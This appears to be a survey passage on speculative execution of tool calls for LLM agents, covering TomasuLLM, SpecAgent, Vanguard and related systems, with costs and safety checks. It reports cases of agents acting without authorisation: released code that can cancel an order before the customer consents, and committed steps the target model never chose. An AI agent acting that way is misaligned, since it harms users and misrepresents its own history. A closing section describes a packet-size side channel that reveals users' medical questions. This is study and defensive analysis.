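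## TomasuLLM: running commands and tests ahead of time in copies of the workspace

Guessed commands are harder to discard than guessed tokens. A wrong clean-up command can delete files that the agent still needs, and a test that starts before the agent has fixed a bug will report the bug as still there.

AOSpec's sandbox forks solve this, but any change to the official files makes them useless, and coding agents edit files all the time. TomasuLLM, built by Yu and colleagues, records which files each guessed command read and discards the result only if one of those files has changed.

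Yu and colleagues first measured how much time agents spent waiting for tools in 212 recorded runs from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. The average run made 266 tool calls and spent 9,315 seconds, more than two and a half hours, inside tools. Running calls in parallel when the model requested them together saved only 54 seconds.

### Execute early, commit in order

TomasuLLM is named after Robert Tomasulo, who designed a method for running instructions on IBM's System/360 Model 91 computer in the 1960s. In his method, an instruction starts as soon as its operands (its inputs, such as two numbers to add) are available, even if earlier instructions are still waiting for theirs. Later processors combined this method with speculative execution, which commits results only in the program's order.

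The same arrangement can work for tool calls, because many do not depend on the previous call. In one SWE-Marathon run, an agent building a copy of the messaging app Slack made six calls in a row. Judging by the files each call read and wrote, only four had to run one after another.

*hS* (Liargkovas, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had already applied the idea to shell scripts, which are lists of commands for the computer to run. It runs later commands early in private copies of the file system, records what each one reads and writes, and commits the results in the order of the script. On 49 scripts it was on average 2.6 times as fast as Bash, the usual program for running them, although seven scripts ran slower. The private copies matter because, without them, a guessed command can write a file that a required command later reads. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) describes this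 problem in a tool for compiling software, where recovering can mean starting the build again.

A processor or script runner executes a program that is already written, so only the choice of branch is unknown. An agent's next call does not exist until the target model writes it, so TomasuLLM has to guess the text of the call and later check the guess. A command such as "run the tests" also doesn't list the files it will open, whereas a processor instruction identifies the numbers it needs.

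### A test guessed before an edit and a restart

TomasuLLM uses two draft models. An 8-billion-parameter model guesses the next tool call, and a 35-billion-parameter model, built to imitate how environments respond, predicts what the call will return. The smaller model can then use that prediction to guess the following call without waiting for the real result. A chain of guesses can be up to six calls long.

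Each guessed call gets its own fork of the workspace. The fork shares unchanged data with the original and stores only its own changes. A call can run as soon as everything it reads exists.

Suppose the agent building the Slack copy is about to edit a file called logic.js, restart the server so that it loads the new code, and run a test against the server. Three guesses made along the way would go as follows:

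| Guessed call | When | What TomasuLLM does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a settings file | Before the edit | Runs it at once | The edit leaves the file alone, so the result is usable |
| Check the syntax of logic.js | Before the edit | Runs it at once | The edit replaces the file, so the system discards the result and runs the check again |
| Test the server | After the edit, before the restart | Prepares a fork and waits | The test starts as soon as the restart has finished |

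A test that read logic.js before the edit would end the same way as the syntax check. Copying files early does not help with a test of the server, because all the forks share one running server. Until that server restarts, any test of it would run against the old code.

Waiting still leaves something to gain, because the test can run while the target writes its request for it.

Yu and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones, using ten recorded runs that they had kept out of the draft model's training data:

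| Rule | Running time (no speculation = 1) | Calls run again per task |
|---|---|---|
| Wait only for things that do not exist yet | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| Never wait | 0.68 | 12.4 |
| Wait whenever an unfinished change might matter | 0.85 | 2.1 |

The system wastes work testing the old server if it never waits, but it runs little ahead of time if it waits too readily. None of the three rules causes the system to commit a wrong result, because it uses a separate set of checks to decide what to commit.

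### Four checks before a result counts

When the target model writes its own next call, the system looks for a fork that has already run it. It uses the stored result only if four checks pass:

1. **Same action.** The tool, its arguments, the working folder and the environment settings must be those the target asked for.
2. **Fresh inputs.** Every file the command read must still have the same content, and every file it looked for without success must still be missing. If the command used the server, the server must still be running the same version of the code. The fork must also have started from a state that became official.
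3. **Sound observation.** The stored result must be intact and in the standard form for that kind of tool. For a test, the standard form keeps the exit code, the failed tests, and the types and locations of errors. It drops running times, process numbers and the names of temporary folders.
4. **Safe effects.** It must still be possible to apply the command's file changes to the official workspace, and the outcome must match the recorded one.

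If all four pass, the fork becomes the official workspace, or the system copies the fork's changes into it. If any fails, the system discards the fork and runs the target's call normally. Results become official in the order of the target's calls, so the result of a test that finishes early stays hidden until every earlier step has committed.

To check a command's inputs, TomasuLLM needs a complete list of what the command read, so it runs commands under a tracing tool that Curtsinger and Barowy (2022) developed in *Riker* for compiling software. The tool tracks the requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as opening or renaming a file, and also records lookups that fail. For example, when a user types "gcc", the name of a compiler, the system may look first in the user's own folder, find nothing, and use the standard copy. If someone later puts a different gcc in the user's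 folder, the same command runs a different program, even though no file that it read has changed.

These checks don't use the predicted result. If the real result differs from the prediction, the system still commits the real one but discards later guesses that relied on the prediction. The 35-billion-parameter model predicted 65% of results correctly without extra training. In the ten test runs, 82% of chains committed at least one call and none committed more than four. Wrong calls ended 36% of chains, wrong predicted results 26%, changed inputs 17%, calls that aren't allowed to run early 14%, and timeouts 7%.

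### What may never run early

TomasuLLM never runs a guessed edit, because the content of an edit depends on what the agent has read and decided, and the draft model would be inventing it. Restarts also wait for the target model, because they change a server that other commands use. The system also waits before saving a checkpoint, submitting the agent's final work, or doing anything whose effects it cannot hold back, such as sending a message.

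The system also runs a command early only if it can trace the command completely. Tracing covers the programs that a command starts on the same machine, but not databases, browsers, detached background programs or remote services. The prototype therefore never runs calls to remote services early.

A system could instead run risky calls early only when it is confident in the guess. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPECMEM* on simulated streams of 400 tool calls, 45% of them to tools with irreversible effects, such as transferring money. The system always guessed that the user would repeat their previous call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user meant something else. It measured confidence by how similar the new request was to the stored one.

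| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions | Early runs that did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run irreversible calls if similarity is above 0.7 | 40 | 244 |
| Never run irreversible calls early | 0 | 214 |

A higher threshold does not solve the problem, because some wrong guesses had a similarity of 0.9995 when Song and colleagues replayed real model outputs on BFCL tasks. The last rule gives zero by definition, but it delays about 41 correct calls and works only if every tool is labelled correctly. Song and colleagues also warn against treating a call as safe because it is harmless to repeat. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but if it is the wrong file, it is still lost.

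### Copying running programs

TomasuLLM has to wait for restarts because its forks do not include the shared server. Other systems copy running programs along with the files, which takes longer. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for agents, reports that a snapshot of the files alone takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a snapshot of a Firecracker virtual machine (a simulated computer), including its running programs, takes 0.2 to 2 seconds. Restoring only the files can leave them inconsistent with the running programs. For example, a server may keep running code that the rollback has removed from the disk.

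In *BunshinRL*, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) built forks that contain a whole desktop with its open applications. Each fork shares with the original all memory that neither has changed. They used the forks to train an 8-billion-parameter model on OSWorld, a benchmark of office and browser tasks. The model attempts the same tasks many times, so a small classifier can guess its next calls from earlier attempts. The system speculates only on the attempts that are usually slowest, because the next training step cannot start until every attempt has finished.

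Speculation cut the time for one pass through the tasks by 8%, from 20.8 to 19.2 minutes. Reusing stored results when an attempt began with the same calls as an earlier one cut it further, to 17.0 minutes. Peak memory rose only from 69 to 70 GiB. Copying the whole desktop makes it possible to run guessed clicks as well as guessed commands, but the system cannot undo anything that happens outside the workspace. Each copy closes its connections to external services and opens new ones, because a remote server cannot treat several copies as the same client.

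### Speed and the share of tool time

Yu and colleagues ran TomasuLLM live, with the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B as the target. They compared it with the same agent without speculation, running each task three times in each configuration:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share of time in tools | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 35% | 1.31 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 | 40% | 1.35 |
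| SWE-Marathon | 18 | 24% | 1.27 |

SWE-bench Verified is a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached the six-hour session limit. For those seven, the speed-up compares how long each system took to complete the same number of tool calls, whether or not it finished the task.

The SWE-Marathon average hides large differences. The gains rise with each task's ceiling of 1/(1 − f), where f is its share of time in tools:

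| SWE-Marathon task | Share of time in tools | Highest possible speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zstd decoder | 3.6% | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Slack clone | 12.0% | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Embedding eval | 48.5% | 1.94 | 1.51 |
| Network alignment | 62.7% | 2.68 | 1.78 |
| Parameter golf | 74.0% | 3.85 | 2.07 |

In half of the 18 tasks, tools took up 12% of the time or less, so running them early could save little. On Parameter golf, the speed-up exceeded 1.35, the most possible when tool calls run one after another, so calls from different turns must have overlapped. A version that ran only the next read-only call early had an average speed-up of 1.16 on the same 18 tasks.

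Going by the published times, TomasuLLM hid about 70% of the tool time on each of the 18 tasks. That share is surprisingly even given that the tasks ranged from 301 to 7,677 calls, and especially given that the target accepted only 42% of the guessed calls.

The draft model's training data may have helped on SWE-Marathon. Yu and colleagues trained it on 177 recorded runs by other agents on the same benchmark. They held out test data by run, not by task, so the training data probably included other attempts at the test tasks. It included no runs from SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, where the gains were at least as large.

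Changing the target model made little difference to the speed-ups. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the target and a draft model retrained on its actions, 17 of the 18 speed-ups stayed within 0.03 of the earlier ones.

### When a guess pays for itself

Forking the workspace takes about 0.08 seconds for a command that only reads and 3 to 5.5 seconds for a test that needs its own copy of some data. Tracing, checking and committing bring the total overhead to 1–3 seconds for most calls and 8–12 seconds for those that copy data. The median call took 2.1 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, 8.5 on Terminal-Bench and 12 on SWE-Marathon. Guessing a typical SWE-bench call correctly therefore saves almost nothing, and most of the gain must come from a few long calls.

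The guesses also have to be right often enough. Yu and colleagues tried four versions of the draft model on the ten recorded runs:

| Draft model | Guessed calls accepted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 22% | 1.12 |
| Early in training | 30% | 1.45 |
| Midway through training | 37% | 1.80 |
| Fully trained | 42% | 2.05 |

The speed-up rises almost linearly with the acceptance rate, by about 0.47 for every ten percentage points. Extrapolating gives a speed-up of 1 at an acceptance rate of about 20%, below which speculation would make the agent slower.

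This threshold is only a rough guide, because no version of the draft scored that low and the ten runs gained far more than the benchmarks did. On the same ten runs, the comparison of waiting rules gives a speed-up of 1.72 (1/0.58) for the full system instead of 2.05. Tasks with shorter tool calls would need a higher acceptance rate to break even.

TomasuLLM uses extra hardware to run faster. The target model does almost the same work as before, reading 8.3 million tokens per task instead of 8.2 million, but the two draft models add 1,480 seconds of GPU time to the target's 1,640, and the sandboxes use 1.56 times as much processor time. An operator could use the extra GPU time to run nearly one more agent, so the system makes sense mainly when someone is waiting for a single result.

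### How well the checks held up

The agent solved an average of 41.7% of the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks both with and without speculation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.3 to +4.3 percentage points, which rules out a large loss but not a small one. These were live runs, so speculation could change what the agent did, which was not possible in AOSpec's replayed runs.

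Yu and colleagues also looked for individual errors. They sampled one call in ten from the SWE-Marathon runs, which gave 4,010 records of the checks at work, and found no case in which the system had committed a wrong result. If the true error rate were r, the chance of seeing no errors in 4,010 independent records would be

$$(1-r)^{4010}$$

This probability falls to 5% at r = 0.075%, which is the reported upper bound. At that rate, the longest task, with 7,677 calls, would still have about six errors. The bound is looser for guessed calls alone, because the 4,010 records include edits, which TomasuLLM never guesses.

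An audit that finds no errors does not prove that the checks would catch one. Yu and colleagues therefore planted 20 faults:

| Planted fault | Cases | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A file changed after the command had read it | 4 | Check on inputs |
| A file that had been missing appeared | 3 | Check on inputs |
| A renamed folder made a path lead elsewhere | 3 | Check on inputs |
| A test depended on a server that had yet to restart | 3 | The system made the test wait |
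| The result contained the time or a random value | 3 | Check on the observation |
| The command read something outside the traced programs | 2 | The system did not run it early |
| The command sent data over the network | 2 | The system did not run it early |

The system stopped all 20 faults. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but the sample is small. Checks that missed one fault in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. The faults were also of kinds the designers had already thought of.

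### Same inputs, different results

All four checks rest on the assumption that a command's result and effects depend only on what it read. If those inputs have not changed, the early result should match the result of a normal run.

Tests often break this assumption. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests and could explain only 42% of them from the test code and logs, so an operator cannot reliably identify such tests in advance and keep them from running early. Coding agents may make the problem worse. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic analysis flagged 43.5% of agent-written tests as possibly flaky, compared with 30.1% of human-written tests.

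Curtsinger and Barowy's tool makes a weaker assumption, that the outputs of two runs with equivalent inputs are interchangeable even if they differ. An early result from a flaky test is then acceptable, because a normal run could have produced it too. This is similar to the guarantee for sampled tokens, where the text may differ but its probability stays the same.

A test's probability of passing, though, can depend on the conditions under which it runs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites evidence that computing resources and network availability affect the results of tests and builds. TomasuLLM can run up to eight sandboxes at once, so a test with a time limit may fail more often on a busy machine than it would alone. The files would be the same, so the check on inputs would pass and the agent would receive a failure that a normal run might not have produced. None of the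 20 planted faults was of this kind.

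## SpecAgent and Vanguard: judging a drafted action instead of matching it

TomasuLLM, like LEAP and the planning systems, keeps a guessed call only if the target model writes the same call itself. The target therefore has to write every step in full, and the system discards drafts that would have worked just as well. In a semantic check, a model instead reads the drafted steps and decides whether they are valid. This is much faster because the target can read all the drafted steps in one run and then write only a short verdict.

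The idea comes from work on long chains of reasoning. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) scores each drafted step with a process reward model, which is trained to grade single steps. In SpecReason, the target model checks the steps instead, as the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes.

### How a judge changes the result

With a judge, the system no longer produces what the target would have produced. Let q(x) be the chance that the draft model proposes step x, p(x) the chance that the target would choose it, and w(x) the chance that the judge accepts it. If the judge rejects a draft, the target writes a step of its own. The system therefore ends up with x with probability

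$$P(x) = w(x)\,q(x) + \Big(1-\sum_{x'} w(x')\,q(x')\Big)\,p(x)$$

The first term covers accepted drafts, and the second covers rejected drafts after which the target chooses x. The rule for tokens draws the replacement from an adjusted distribution that makes the total equal p(x), but a judge makes no such correction.

Suppose a customer asks about an order. Looking it up by order number and looking it up by email address both work, but cancelling it would be a mistake. With the probabilities from the earlier three-way example, the results are:

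| Action | Target alone | Draft alone | Judge that rejects only "cancel" | Judge that rejects only "look up by number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up by number | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Look up by email | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Cancel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The large target model makes the mistake 10% of the time on its own. Adding a good judge cuts this to 2%, while a bad judge raises it to 24%, which is worse than the draft model working alone. A poor draft model only slows the system under exact match, but with a judge, the quality of the work depends on both the drafts and the judge.

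The reward-guided method accepts this on purpose. On mathematics and science questions, it needed up to 4.4 times less arithmetic than the target alone, and its accuracy was on average up to 3.5 points higher than that of ordinary speculative decoding. *Arbitrage* (2025) points out that a judge with a fixed threshold can waste time, because the system calls the target whenever a draft scores low, even if the target would do no better on that step.

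### A yes-or-no question for research agents

*DualSpec* applies the check to agents that search the web. These agents mostly either search for a phrase or visit a page from the results. A small model drafts the searches after reasoning, and the large model drafts most of the visits without reasoning. The large model then judges whether the agent is making progress, answering Yes or No. It is instructed to answer No if the agent repeats itself, drifts from the user's goal or gives an answer that the search results do not support.

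The system accepts the draft if the answer is confident enough:

$$\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) \;\ge\; \tau$$

When a drafted step is rejected, the large model reasons in full and writes the step itself. It writes no reasoning for accepted steps, so the system can save model time as well as tool time.

The threshold τ controls how many of the steps the large model writes. Success rose with the large model's share of steps until that share reached 20–30%, then levelled off near the success rate of the large model alone. With the threshold set for a share of about 20%, agents ran 1.33 to 3.28 times as fast, with an average of about 2. On 103 GAIA questions, a 72-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter draft model solved 63.1%, the same as the large model alone, in 42% less time.

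The judge missed some bad drafts. When the small model also drafted the visits, with the same check, success on those questions fell to 56.3%. The drop is only about seven questions, but it is in the direction the formula predicts.

### SpecAgent: reviewing several steps at once

DualSpec checks one step at a time, and its actions only read. A customer-service agent also changes records, and a wrong change is hard to take back. SpecAgent, which Wang and colleagues present in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, places its check just before such a change. (It is unrelated to AgentSpec, the method for copying tokens on busy servers.)

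Suppose a customer wants a refund. One cycle works like this:

1. The draft model finds the customer's account, looks up the order and checks the refund policy. These calls only read, so the system runs each one immediately, and the draft model sees the real result before it writes the next step.
2. The draft model then asks to exchange the item. This would change the order, so the system holds the call.
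3. The target reads the history and all four drafted steps in one prefill. It writes a short verdict that says how many steps to keep, why it rejects the next one, and, if possible, which call should replace it.
4. Here the target keeps three steps and replaces the exchange with a refund. The system runs the refund, and the draft model continues from there.

If the target accepts all four steps, the system runs the held call. Otherwise, it keeps only the steps before the first rejected one, because every later step builds on the mistake. If the target's replacement for the rejected step is missing or invalid, the target writes that step in one ordinary turn.

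Under its instructions, the target judges whether each step is justified, not whether it would have taken the same step. The written policy must justify any change to a record, and the customer must have explicitly consented where the policy requires it. The target sees the drafted calls and their results but not the draft model's reasoning.

This arrangement leaves two gaps in review. After six or eight reads in a row without a change, depending on the benchmark, the system commits them without review. On the customer-service tasks, it also sends the draft model's replies to the customer unreviewed, even though a sent message can't be taken back. Wang and colleagues also tried holding replies for review, but this more than tripled the number of calls to the target model and did not improve success.

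### The cost of a review

Wang and colleagues estimate the time required by counting how many steps each review commits. Let a be the chance that the target accepts a drafted step, n the number of steps under review, v a verdict's length relative to an ordinary target step, r the share of rejections that need a separate turn to repair, and c the time to draft a step relative to a target step.

A review commits at least one step, because the target supplies a replacement for a rejected first step. Adding up the chances of longer runs, as for tokens, gives the average:

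$$1 + a + \dots + a^{n-1} = \frac{1-a^n}{1-a}$$

This is one term shorter than the formula for tokens because a fully accepted segment gives no bonus step. The target has only evaluated the drafts and has not yet generated a step itself.

The target writes one verdict per review and needs a repair with probability 1 − aⁿ. Its time per committed step, as a share of the time it would need alone, is therefore

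$$R = \frac{1-a}{1-a^n}\,v + r\,(1-a)$$

Adding the time for drafting gives the total time:

$$L = R + c\,n\,\frac{1-a}{1-a^n}$$

Suppose the target reviews four drafted steps at a time and accepts 80% of steps. Suppose also that a verdict is half as long as a step, drafting a step takes 0.15 of a target step, and 20% of rejections need a separate repair. Each review then commits 2.95 steps on average, including corrected ones. The verdict takes 0.5 of a target step, repairs average 0.12 (20% of the 59% of reviews that contain a rejection), and the four drafts take 0.6. Per committed step, the target runs for 0.21 of its usual time and the whole process takes 0.41 of the usual total time, a speed-up of 2.4.

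The saving depends heavily on acceptance:

| Acceptance rate | Target's time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

With these settings, SpecAgent breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 0.23. The formula ignores the time tools take and treats the steps in a segment as independent. It also counts a whole prefill as a single run, which is reasonable only while memory bandwidth limits the server. Even so, the predicted share of work left for the target was within 0.01 of the estimated memory traffic on all four benchmarks. However, Wang and colleagues used the measured numbers of reviews and repairs in the prediction.

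### What SpecAgent saved and what it lost

The target model in the main tests was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and ran on 16 GPUs. The draft model, from the same family, had 4 billion parameters and ran on one GPU.

| Benchmark | Success: draft alone | Success: target alone | Success: SpecAgent | Seconds: target alone | Seconds: SpecAgent | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
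| tau2-bench, airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 305 | 126 | 30% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 162 | 88 | 38% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 307 | 175 | 38% |
| VitaBench (food delivery) | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 197 | 135 | 87% |

On tau2-bench, SpecAgent roughly halved the time with little or no loss in success rate. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference in success run from −5.3 to +5.3 points for airline tasks and from −4.7 to +2.9 for retail, so a loss of a few points is possible. The draft model was already good at these tasks, so the judge had only a 6 to 8 point gap to close.

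The other two benchmarks were harder. SpecAgent recovered 75% of the gap between the small and the large model on VitaBench, but only 44% on AutomationBench. There it solved nearly a third fewer tasks than the large model did alone, but finished in 57% of the time.

The extra arithmetic comes from processing more prompt tokens. Each review sends the target a prompt with its own instructions, which can reuse little of the KV cache from the target's other prompts. On VitaBench, the target processed 28,400 new prompt tokens per task instead of 12,500. Memory bandwidth is the bottleneck on a lightly loaded server, so this processing adds little time there. Wang and colleagues ran eight tasks at once in their tests. According to them, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on their chips when more than about 37 requests run together, and the extra 30–87% of arithmetic would then start to add time.

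SpecAgent also needs a draft model that is faster than the target. Wang and colleagues ran the draft model on a desktop graphics card and rented three larger target models over the internet. The targets generated 36–50% as many tokens as they did alone, and the cost fell to 59–81% of the original, but two of the three pairings were slower. The success rate fell in all three, including from 76.2% to 67.3% with GLM-5.

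Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on the retail tasks by telling the target model to accept only the exact step it would have taken itself. Success fell from 87.7% to 82.5%, and the amount of arithmetic rose by 70%, because the target rejected valid steps and wrote new ones. This strict check has none of the guarantees of a true exact match, because the target still only read the drafts and had to predict its own choice without writing it out.

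### Why the ported Speculative Actions lost tasks

In the same experiments, the Speculative Actions code that Ye and colleagues released solved fewer tasks than even the 4-billion-parameter model alone. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe what the code does.

Whenever the target replies to the customer, the draft model guesses the customer's next message. A second copy of the target continues from that guess for up to five tool calls. These calls run in the live environment, and nothing filters out those that change records. When the real message arrives, the code adds the results to the agent's history without checking whether the guess was right.

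Suppose the agent asks a customer whether to cancel an order, and the draft model guesses that the customer will say yes. The code can then cancel the order before the customer answers. If the customer says no, the order has already been cancelled, and the history contains a cancellation that nobody requested.

Wang and colleagues think this explains part of the loss, but they did not trace individual failures. Their result applies to the released code, not to the published design. The background work did not save time either. An airline task took 666 seconds, more than twice as long as with the target alone, because the extra calls competed for the same model.

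### Vanguard: a third model looks at the screen

SpecAgent's target model still has to check most of the drafts. *Vanguard* gives this job to a third model, the judge, so the target runs only when the judge rejects a step. Vanguard's agents browse websites, operate phones or control a household robot, working from images of their surroundings. A drafted action can sound sensible and still click a button that is not on the screen, so the judge needs the image too.

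At each step, a draft model with 2 billion parameters proposes four actions. The judge is Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of each possible answer to a question. For each action, Jev receives the task, the screenshot and a question such as "Is this the correct next action toward completing the task?" The system runs the action with the highest probability of "yes" if that probability is at least τ. Otherwise, the 8-billion-parameter target model writes the step.

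The threshold has a direct meaning if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, which means that of all the actions it scores at 0.8, 80% are right. An accepted action with score s is then wrong with probability 1 − s. Since every accepted score is at least τ, the error rate among accepted actions satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; 1-\tau$$

If the scores are off by at most ε, the bound becomes 1 − τ + ε. Choosing the highest of four scores favours actions that the judge overrates, so the scores have to be calibrated after this choice as well as before it.

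The experiments on web, phone and household tasks used thresholds of about 0.5, which allow up to half of accepted actions to be wrong. On EB-ALFRED, the household benchmark, only 13.5% were wrong, because most scores were far above the threshold. On AndroidControl, a phone benchmark, 48.7% were wrong, but the target model would have been wrong on 51.5% of those steps.

The bound also applies to single actions, not to whole tasks. If 95% of accepted actions are right and errors are independent, a run of ten contains no errors only about 60% of the time.

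### How a small model beat a larger one

The table compares the draft model alone, the target alone and Vanguard. The first three rows cover single steps, each starting from the recorded correct history. The last three cover whole tasks, in which an agent's mistakes carry over into later steps.

| Benchmark | Draft alone | Target alone | Vanguard | Steps the target wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (websites) | 43.2% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 24% |
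| AndroidControl (phones) | 32.4% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 19% |
| EB-ALFRED (household) | 60.6% | 74.2% | 77.4% | 28% |
| BabyAI, go to an object | 37% | 61% | 86% | 25% |
| BabyAI, pick up an object | 16% | 36% | 65% | 25% |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 12.1% | 28.0% | 29.3% | 29% |

Vanguard clearly beat the target on Mind2Web, EB-ALFRED and the two BabyAI tasks, which take place in a small grid world. On AndroidControl and AndroidWorld, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

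The small model gets several attempts, and the judge can often recognise the right one. On Mind2Web, at least one of the small model's four proposals was right on 62.8% of steps, nearly as often as the target's single answer, and not always on the same steps. Across 16 combinations of models and benchmarks, Vanguard's advantage over the target grew as the proposals included the right action more often relative to the target's own accuracy. Vanguard did worse than the target when the proposals included the right action much less often than the target found it. For example, with a draft and a target from the Qwen3.5 family on AndroidControl, success fell from 47.4% to 43.8%.

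Most of the improvement comes from the judge. When the 8-billion-parameter model proposed four actions itself and the judge chose among them, success on one part of Mind2Web rose from 64.4% to 71.1%, though each step took about 1.36 times as long. The 2-billion-parameter draft model reached about 66.5% on the same part.

Vanguard's judge relied on the screenshot. Without it, success on Mind2Web fell to 63.1%, about the level of the target model alone. With a screenshot from a different task, success fell to 60.8%. Showing the judge the draft model's reasoning also lowered success, to 62.5%, perhaps because a fluent argument makes a wrong action more convincing.

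The target itself was a weaker judge. Its probabilities for the same question were almost all near zero or one, so moving the threshold had little effect. On AndroidControl, the success rate was 44.0% with the target as judge and 51.0% for Vanguard.

Vanguard saves less time than these results might suggest. On Mind2Web, the four proposals take 1.26 seconds, the judge 0.56 seconds and a target step 2.98 seconds. The target writes 24% of the steps, so the average step takes

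$$1.26 + 0.56 + 0.24 \times 2.98 = 2.54 \text{ seconds}$$

This is about 1.17 times as fast as the target alone, close to the measured speed-ups of 1.15 and 1.17. With a 27-billion-parameter target, which takes longer per step, the speed-up was 1.33 to 1.36. EAGLE-3, the token-level method, made the 8-billion-parameter target about 1.6 times as fast without changing its answers except through rounding. Vanguard is therefore mainly a way to get better actions in slightly less time.

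### Committing steps that no stronger model has checked

Two other systems save the cost of checking by leaving out some of the checks.

**SPAgent.** In *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's first searches are easy to guess. In 73.4% of cases, a model chose the same first action without reasoning as it did with reasoning. By the sixth step, this had fallen to 11.2%. SPAgent therefore skips the reasoning at the start of a task. The model proposes three searches, and the system uses their results without checking whether the model would have chosen the same searches after reasoning.

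The only safeguard is that the same model scores the plausibility of each search from 1 to 5. Once all three scores fall below a threshold, the system switches to ordinary reasoning and from then on reuses an early search only if it matches the one the model chooses.

*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) compares only the first call in a drafted sequence with the target model's own choice. The system first collects macros, which are sequences of tool calls that recur in past successful runs. During a task, a 4-billion-parameter model runs ahead of the 27-billion-parameter target in a sandbox fork. If the target's next call matches the first drafted call, and the following drafted calls fit a known macro, the system commits them all. The target never decides on the later steps, but they appear in its history as if it had chosen them.

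Both systems were faster, usually with little change in success:

| System and test | Success: target alone | Success: with unchecked steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAgent, Qwen2.5-32B, three question sets | 48.5% | 51.3% | 1.48 |
| SPAgent, Gemma-3-27B, three question sets | 51.3% | 51.3% | 1.10 |
| Speculative Macro Commit, tau2-bench telecom | 99.5% | 99.5% | 1.23 |
| Speculative Macro Commit, AppWorld (everyday apps) | 41.7% | 40.5% | 1.82 |

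The speed-ups for Speculative Macro Commit include the gain from running the draft model ahead and reusing single steps that match. Those two techniques alone gave speed-ups of 1.10x on the telecom tasks and 1.68x on AppWorld, so committing unchecked steps accounts for only a small part of the AppWorld figure. The system also uses three GPUs instead of one.

Liu and colleagues measured how often an unchecked sequence was what the target would have done. On 100 telecom tasks, they held back the commit, let the target continue and compared:

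| Condition for committing | Sequences that matched the target's own |
|---|---|
| The history fits a known macro | 34.6% |
| The draft model has also run the same steps | 70.6% |
| The target has also confirmed the first step | 87.9% |
| At least one more step follows the first | 90.4% |

Even under the strictest of these conditions, about one sequence in ten differed from the target's own choice. The full system adds further checks, such as discarding outdated drafts, and in its 158 commits the task always ended with the same outcome. This is a weaker test than matching the target's actions, because a task can succeed by a different route, and 158 commits are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 1.9% per commit. In a simpler version that committed any sequence fitting a macro, without the draft model or the checks, success on the full telecom benchmark fell from 99.5% to 96.5%,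 and failures rose from 11 to about 80 of 2,285 tasks.

An unchecked mistake can do more harm in Speculative Macro Commit than in SPAgent. SPAgent's unchecked steps are Wikipedia searches, so a wrong one adds some irrelevant text to the history and may turn up something useful. Speculative Macro Commit can commit steps that change records. On AppWorld, it uses hand-written rules to block irreversible or unknown calls, and it repeats other changes in the live environment to confirm that they give the same result. These rules check whether a step is safe to commit, but not whether the user wanted it.

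## Ghost tool calls: what wrong guesses reveal to outsiders

The safeguards described so far protect files and records from wrong guesses, but an outsider who can see the guesses, or only their traces in network traffic, may still learn something about the user. This is true of guessed tokens as well as guessed actions.

### What packet sizes show

Most chat services send text to the user as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone on the network path can see the size and timing of each packet. With speculative decoding, a round that accepts four drafted tokens sends more text than a round that rejects the first one. An observer can therefore estimate from packet sizes how many guesses were accepted in each round, and this pattern depends on the text.

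In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pattern can reveal which question a patient asked a medical chatbot. Their attacker might be an internet provider that can also use the chatbot. The attacker first sends the chatbot 50 questions, up to 30 times each, and records the packet sizes. The attacker then trains a classifier on these recordings to match a patient's traffic to one of the questions. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

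| System | Source of the drafts | Questions identified, temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Copying from a store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A separate small model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases saved from the model's own guesses | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | A small network added to the target | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Answers vary more between runs at higher temperatures, so most of the patterns are harder to recognise. The attack was also less accurate when the attacker had trained on differently worded versions of the questions, identifying at most 19–40% of them, depending on the system. Wei and colleagues ran all four systems themselves, the last on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user.

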